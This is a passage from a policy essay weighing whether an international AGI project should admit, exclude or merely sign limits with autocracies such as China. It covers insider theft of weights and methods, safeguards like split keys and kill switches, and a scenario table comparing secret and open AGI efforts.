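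Khan's case is a warning about shared projects, but not specifically about autocratic members, since Pakistan was outside Urenco and had an elected civilian government at the time. Excluding a country does not protect a project whose contractors employ its citizens, and an AGI project would have many contractors. Membership might have made things worse, because Pakistan could then have officially sent several engineers to Almelo instead of relying on one volunteer.

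The case also shows how much work can remain after a theft. Pakistan still had to build a plant and buy parts abroad, which took years and gave outsiders a chance to notice. A government that stole AI methods would likewise need chips and skilled people to use them. Stolen weights are worse, because a trained model will run as soon as someone loads it onto enough suitable chips.

### Four safeguards

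MacAskill meant the split weights and kill switches to guard against the United States, but they are less effective against an autocratic member, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Diversion from inside | Secret effort alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the keys to the weights | Stops theft of a stored copy, but not of methods | No effect |
| Spreading out the data centres | Little effect, and more places to steal from | No effect |
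| Shared kill switches | Stop the use of seized data centres, but not of copied files | No effect |
| Loss of benefits | Deters, if others find out | Deters, if others find out |

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, suggests splitting the keys with a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest version, two people must co-operate to recover a key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one point on the line. Together they can draw the line and read off the key. Either person alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders acting together would learn nothing about the key.

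This protects the weights in storage, but the project has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the computers could then copy them, unless the chips prevented it. Brundage notes that some chips have secure areas for this purpose, but that these were too small for a full-sized model when he wrote. He therefore proposes that the members work on secure chips and data centres before they pool their most advanced research.

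Splitting the keys does not protect methods either. To protect them, Brundage suggests dividing the research among teams so that any one defector knows only part of it. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart in much the same way. Brundage admits that dividing the work might go too far, because members that cannot see the whole project have less reason to trust it.

Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. MacAskill says the United States would get half because electricity is cheap there and the project needs to appeal to Washington. The split would also give the other founders physical control of much of the hardware. It would not make theft harder, since every host government controls the land, the power supply and probably some of the guards. China would host none of the data centres, which keeps the hardware out of its reach but also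 means that the project's staff would have no reason to be in China, where they might notice something suspicious.

The founders could use their kill switches if, for example, the United States tried to take over the data centres after the project had built AGI. The switches would not affect a copy of the model running on a member's own chips. A member that was cheating could even use a switch to turn off the shared project while its own secret project continued. MacAskill's plan avoids this by giving switches only to founders. He also mentions a variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. He offers it because the United States might not accept the stronger version, but it would also be safer to give to a member that the others did not fully trust.

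The threat of losing benefits is the only one of the four that applies to a secret effort alongside the project. A country that lost its good standing would lose its share of the profits, its access to the project's models and its AI trade with members. Petropoulos and colleagues propose similar graduated penalties for their laboratory, from suspended voting rights to expulsion for serious breaches such as unauthorised technology transfer. They argue that international institutions often neglect such rules.

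The threat of expulsion works only if the other members discover the cheating and agree to act. In MacAskill's plan, declaring that a country has lost its good standing is a major decision, so the founders would need to be nearly united. Moscow took six years to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal, and an AI project might finish sooner. An expelled country would also keep what it had already learned. The threat weakens further as a secret effort nears success, because a country that expects to have its own AGI next year has less to fear from losing access to someone else's.

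### Exclude, admit, or do without a shared laboratory

MacAskill wants democracies in charge mainly because of how they might use superintelligence. He thinks they are more likely than autocracies to reflect, compromise and trade. He also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy, since each member would insist on checks against the others and few democratic leaders want absolute power. Petropoulos and colleagues are more concerned about sensitive technology reaching Europe's rivals. Both are reasonable arguments for denying autocracies control of the project and access to its secrets.

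They are weaker as arguments for having no arrangement with autocracies at all. An excluded state has made no promise, so it can build AGI without hiding it. Brundage is fairly hopeful about that case. He expects the shared project to absorb ideas from around the world and let few of them out, while China would have only its own talent and whatever it could steal. This may underrate China, whose best model in March 2026 was only 2.7 per cent behind the best American one on a Stanford comparison that Hajdari cites. However, the comparison covered only released models, and American companies hold stronger ones back.

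Admitting an autocracy on condition that it accept inspections would turn an open rival into a member with something to lose. Like the INF Treaty, this would require a leader willing to let inspectors in, and the inspectors would need access to undeclared sites as well as declared ones. It is hard to imagine Beijing accepting this in exchange for a minority stake in an American-led company.

Forethought's plan includes an option between membership and exclusion. A country could stay outside the project, verifiably keep its training below the limit, and still receive some of the profits, access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The country would then have a lot to lose by exceeding the limit, but it would not have access to the project's laboratory.

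The share offered to China looks too small, though. Half of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and half according to population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 per cent. No Chinese government would give up frontier AI for that, although it might value the promise about sovereignty more than the money. A larger share for large countries would make the offer more serious.

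The remaining option is to agree on limits without a shared laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China each run their own verification effort, built on their intelligence agencies. A shared technical body would give both countries everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Neither would have to trust the other's analysts, and there would be no joint research to steal.

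The two efforts would still be unequal, because Chinese analysts would have far more open sources than American ones. The agreement would also offer less than a joint project, since nobody would get AGI while the agreement was in force. Its drafters would say this is the purpose, but a government that badly wanted AGI might disagree after a few years.

For the United States and China, I think limits are more realistic than full membership of a joint project. Both would require difficult inspections, but full membership would also require sharing secrets.

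### Hidden inside or open outside

Whether it is safer to admit an autocracy or exclude it depends partly on how a member's secret effort would compare with the open one it would run outside. Suppose the state has 2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly the total for China at the end of 2025 that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies. (Abecassis and colleagues put China at only 231,000 that October, but they relied on a database of computing clusters, which would leave out those that nobody had listed.)

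The remaining numbers are invented. If the others exclude the state, it uses half its chips to build AGI. If it joins and cheats, it can hide 50,000 chips. Building AGI takes 2 million chip-years with methods the state could develop on its own, and a secret effort has a one-in-five chance of being exposed each year.

| | Chips | Efficiency of methods | Time to AGI | Chance of staying secret until then |
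|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded, working openly | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 years | Not secret |
| Member, nothing diverted | 50,000 | 1 | 40 years | 0.01% |
| Member, better methods | 50,000 | 3 | 13 years | 5% |
| Member, far better methods | 50,000 | 20 | 2 years | 64% |
| Member, better methods and more hidden chips | 500,000 | 3 | 16 months | 74% |

The secret effort is faster only if the number of hidden chips, multiplied by the advantage in methods, is greater than the number of chips the state would use openly. With 50,000 hidden chips, the methods it took from the project would have to be more than 20 times as efficient as its own. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as the superintelligence agreement assumes, that is a lead of about two years and nine months, and Chinese companies do not seem to be that far behind. A state excluded from the project would also steal what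 it could, so membership would add only what an insider could take and an outsider could not.

The last row is the worrying one, but it probably understates the cheat's chance of being caught. Half a million chips would be much easier to find than 50,000, so that chance should be well above one in five a year.

The table leaves out the danger of false confidence. For MacAskill, one of the main attractions of a joint project is that it could pause for a few months at a time to make its systems safer. Brundage recognises that the time available for a pause would depend on outsiders' efforts, including those that members only suspected. Members would hesitate to pause if they could see a rival catching up, but might pause without realising the risk if the rival were hidden. A secret effort could therefore do more harm than an open one of the same size.

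The table also assumes that the state has to train its own model. It would not need to if it stole the weights of a finished AGI, and 50,000 chips might be enough to run a useful number of copies. Hackers could also attempt the theft from outside the project, so the added risk from membership depends on how much it would improve their chances. A member with no data centres, no share of the keys and no staff in the laboratory would have only a small advantage over an outsider.

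The assumption about methods may be the most fragile. MacAskill considers a scenario where AI systems take over the research and make it 100,000 times more efficient within a year. In that case, 50,000 hidden chips using the latest methods could do the work of 5 billion using the previous year's. Secrets would then matter far more than chips, and giving an untrusted government access to the laboratory would be reckless.

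MacAskill now thinks it more likely that such a software-driven leap would be fairly modest, which is one reason he has become more hesitant about a joint project. A modest leap would make it safer to admit an autocracy, because chips would still matter a great deal and large numbers of them are hard to hide. But it would also give governments less reason to set up the project.
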